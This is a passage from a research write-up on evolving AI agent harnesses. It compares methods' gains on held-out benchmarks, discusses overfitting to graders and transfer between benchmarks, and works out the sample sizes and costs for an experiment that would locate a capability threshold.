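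|---|---|---|---|
| Seed harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The methods scored almost the same on held-out tasks from Harvey LAB. Meta-Harness and RRSI tied at 89.2, and all the evolved harnesses beat the seed by 1.6 to 2.3 points. On the three other benchmarks, RRSI gained 3.9 points and Meta-Harness only 0.9. The harness from Meta-Harness contained a 730-word working method that restated how Harvey LAB grades documents. Those instructions help on any task from that benchmark but much less elsewhere.

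A procedure can appear to lower the threshold c*(p) by helping weak editors adapt to one grader. The choice of test could even reverse the ranking of two procedures, since RRSI had the smallest gain on the tasks used for evolution and the largest on the other benchmarks. Its restrictions alone raised the gain on the other benchmarks from 0.6 to 3.9 points, which is also evidence that procedure matters. Xia and colleagues repeated their own method once and got almost the same average, 43.7, but they report no repeats of the rival methods.

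The largest difference between the two kinds of test occurred in coding. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the solver, RRSI gained 14.1 points on the Terminal-Bench tasks used for evolution and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. In the main runs with RRSI, the largest gain on a benchmark not used for evolution was 4.7 points, and in the repeat runs it was 5.3. (The abstract of the paper gives lower maximums of 6.0 and 4.3, but the results tables contain these larger gains.)

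A smaller gain on another benchmark can reflect less room to improve rather than overfitting. On Harvey LAB, where the seed already scored 89.4, RRSI gained only 1.1 points on the tasks used for evolution, less than on any of the three other benchmarks. The human-written harness also shows how large a gain each benchmark allows, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

*ModularRSI* (2026) tested transfer in both directions, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview as the solver. A harness evolved on terminal tasks raised the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 4.9 points, while one evolved on bug-fixing tasks raised it by 1.9. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 3.0 points after evolution on bug-fixing tasks and 2.4 after evolution on terminal tasks. The share of a gain that transfers therefore depends on the pair of benchmarks, so testing on a single outside benchmark could overstate or understate transfer.

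Spreading the tests over several benchmarks need not cost more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* models the error in ranking AI models with a formula that, at a fixed total number of tasks, has the form

error variance = a + b / (number of benchmarks)

Here b covers advantages that a model has on only some benchmarks, and a covers everything that stays the same when tasks are spread more widely. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means no error. Adding any number of similar tasks to one benchmark raised it by at most 0.097. These figures are for rankings of models, but the same reasoning applies to gains from editing if edits help more on some benchmarks than on others.

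Researchers could save money by testing only on tasks that respond to changes in the harness. Evo-Bench ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 evolved harnesses. For each task, it calculated the correlation, across the harnesses, between the score on that task and the average score on all the other tasks. It dropped the 397 tasks with a correlation of zero or less and favored those with the highest correlations.

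Selecting tasks this way is sensible for comparing editors but risky for finding a zero crossing. The dropped tasks include those on which better harnesses did worse, so removing them makes the average gain look larger and the threshold look lower. With only 12 harnesses, many of the correlations are also partly chance. Three of the four models that wrote the harnesses were later among the nine editors and took the top three places. They may be the best editors, but the tasks could also favour their style of harness. A random sample of tasks is safer for the final test.

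### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points between two prompts when the pass rate is near 50%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If every task run is independent, each arm needs

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 runs.

The two numbers in brackets correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many runs, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample size.

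Running both arms on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because a hard task lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. If the two arms' results on a task have a correlation of r, each arm needs about (1 − r) times as many runs as it would without pairing. In Dan and colleagues' data, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance between attempts. If r is 0.32, pairing reduces the sample from 4,360 to about 2,970 runs per arm, and a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it to about 1,740.

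To estimate the uncertainty of their gains, Xia and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the two harnesses on those same tasks. They sampled whole tasks rather than individual attempts because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

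Neither formula covers the differences between evolution runs. Let σ_E be the standard deviation of the true gain across evolution runs with the same editor, solver, prompt and gate, and σ_M the error in measuring one finished harness. Both are in percentage points. To detect 3 points, each arm needs about

R = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (σ_E² + σ_M²) / 3² evolution runs.

More attempts at each task reduce σ_M but leave σ_E unchanged. The next table assumes 500 held-out tasks, a pass rate near 50% and the same correlation of 0.32.

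| Spread between evolution runs (σ_E) | Runs per arm, one attempt per task | Runs per arm, ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 3 |
| 2 points | 13 | 8 |
| 4 points | 34 | 29 |
| 6 points | 69 | 64 |

With a spread of 2 points, making ten attempts per task would reduce the number of evolution runs needed per arm by five, but would increase the number of task attempts from 6,500 to 40,000. Luna's task runs in Xu's experiment cost 14 cents each on average. At that price, the extra attempts would cost about $4,700, while five more of Luna's evolution runs would cost about $210. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because a handful of runs can't measure σ_E accurately.

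The published repeat runs suggest that σ_E is small for strong editors. Sol's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, although with so few runs the true value could plausibly be as high as about 2.4. The two RRSI runs differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 on the other tests.

Weak editors' results may vary more from run to run. If 30% of an editor's runs contain a serious mistake and lose 9 points, while the rest gain 5, the average gain is 0.8 points and the standard deviation is 6.4. Detecting a difference of 3 points would then take more than 70 runs per arm, no matter how many tasks each harness attempted. Researchers should report the share of runs that end below the seed as well as the average gain, because the average alone would not show that almost a third of the runs did serious damage.

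The full design needs 1,080 evolution runs, ten for each of the 108 combinations. In Xu's four-model experiment, one evolution run cost about $42 for Luna and $650 for Sol. At those prices, the full design would cost roughly $45,000 to $700,000, not counting the final tests.

### A cheaper version

A smaller experiment could use Luna as the only solver, with Luna, Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3 as editors. Each editor would use a shared prompt and a prompt tuned for it, each with and without the strict gate. Eight evolution runs for each of the 16 combinations make 128 runs. If each final harness attempted 300 held-out tasks from several benchmarks, the experiment would cost roughly $15,000 at Xu's prices, including the extra tests for the gate.

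For each editor, combining the runs with and without the gate would give 16 runs per prompt for comparing the two prompts. This would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points if σ_E is 2, but the difference would need to be about 6 points if σ_E is 6. With four editors, the experiment could show whether a prompt or gate turns a weak editor's loss into a gain, but it couldn't locate c*(p) precisely. It also couldn't show whether the threshold depends on the solver, although running the finished harnesses with Sol would give a first indication.

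Researchers should start by repeating Luna's original experiment ten times, which would cost $420 plus about the same for testing. If Luna usually improves its harness, the published loss was bad luck and there is less to explain. If it usually fails, the cheapest next test is to give it the correct diagnosis, which needs only one editing session instead of a full evolution run. The larger comparison makes sense once these results show how much Luna's runs vary.

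The conclusions in the table apply only to the models, prompts, gates and benchmarks in the experiment, and only if the confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out the alternatives.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| c*(p) stays in place, even with a tuned prompt for each editor and a strict gate | Capability sets the threshold within the range tested |
| Tuned prompts lower c*(p), with the gate unchanged | Prompt wording matters, and tests with a shared prompt underrate some editors |
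| The gate lowers c*(p), but new wording does not | The test of the edits matters more than the request for them |
| A weak editor's harness helps other solvers but not the editor itself | The model can write a useful harness but can't use it well |
| A correct diagnosis helps a weak editor, and unrelated text of the same length does not | The editor can write the repair but can't find the fault |
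| Every editor improves the bare seed, and none improves the human-written harness | The gains came from ability that the bare seed left unused |
| Irrelevant edits raise the score as much as real ones | The gain came from chance or from longer text and code |
| Scores rise only on the benchmark used for evolution | The editors adapted the harness to that benchmark |
| The gain is positive for every editor, or for none | Any threshold is outside the range, so the test needs weaker or stronger editors |
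| The gain crosses zero twice | No single threshold exists, and only certain ranges of capability benefit |
| The intervals are too wide to place c*(p) | The experiment needs more evolution runs before it can support any of the views |
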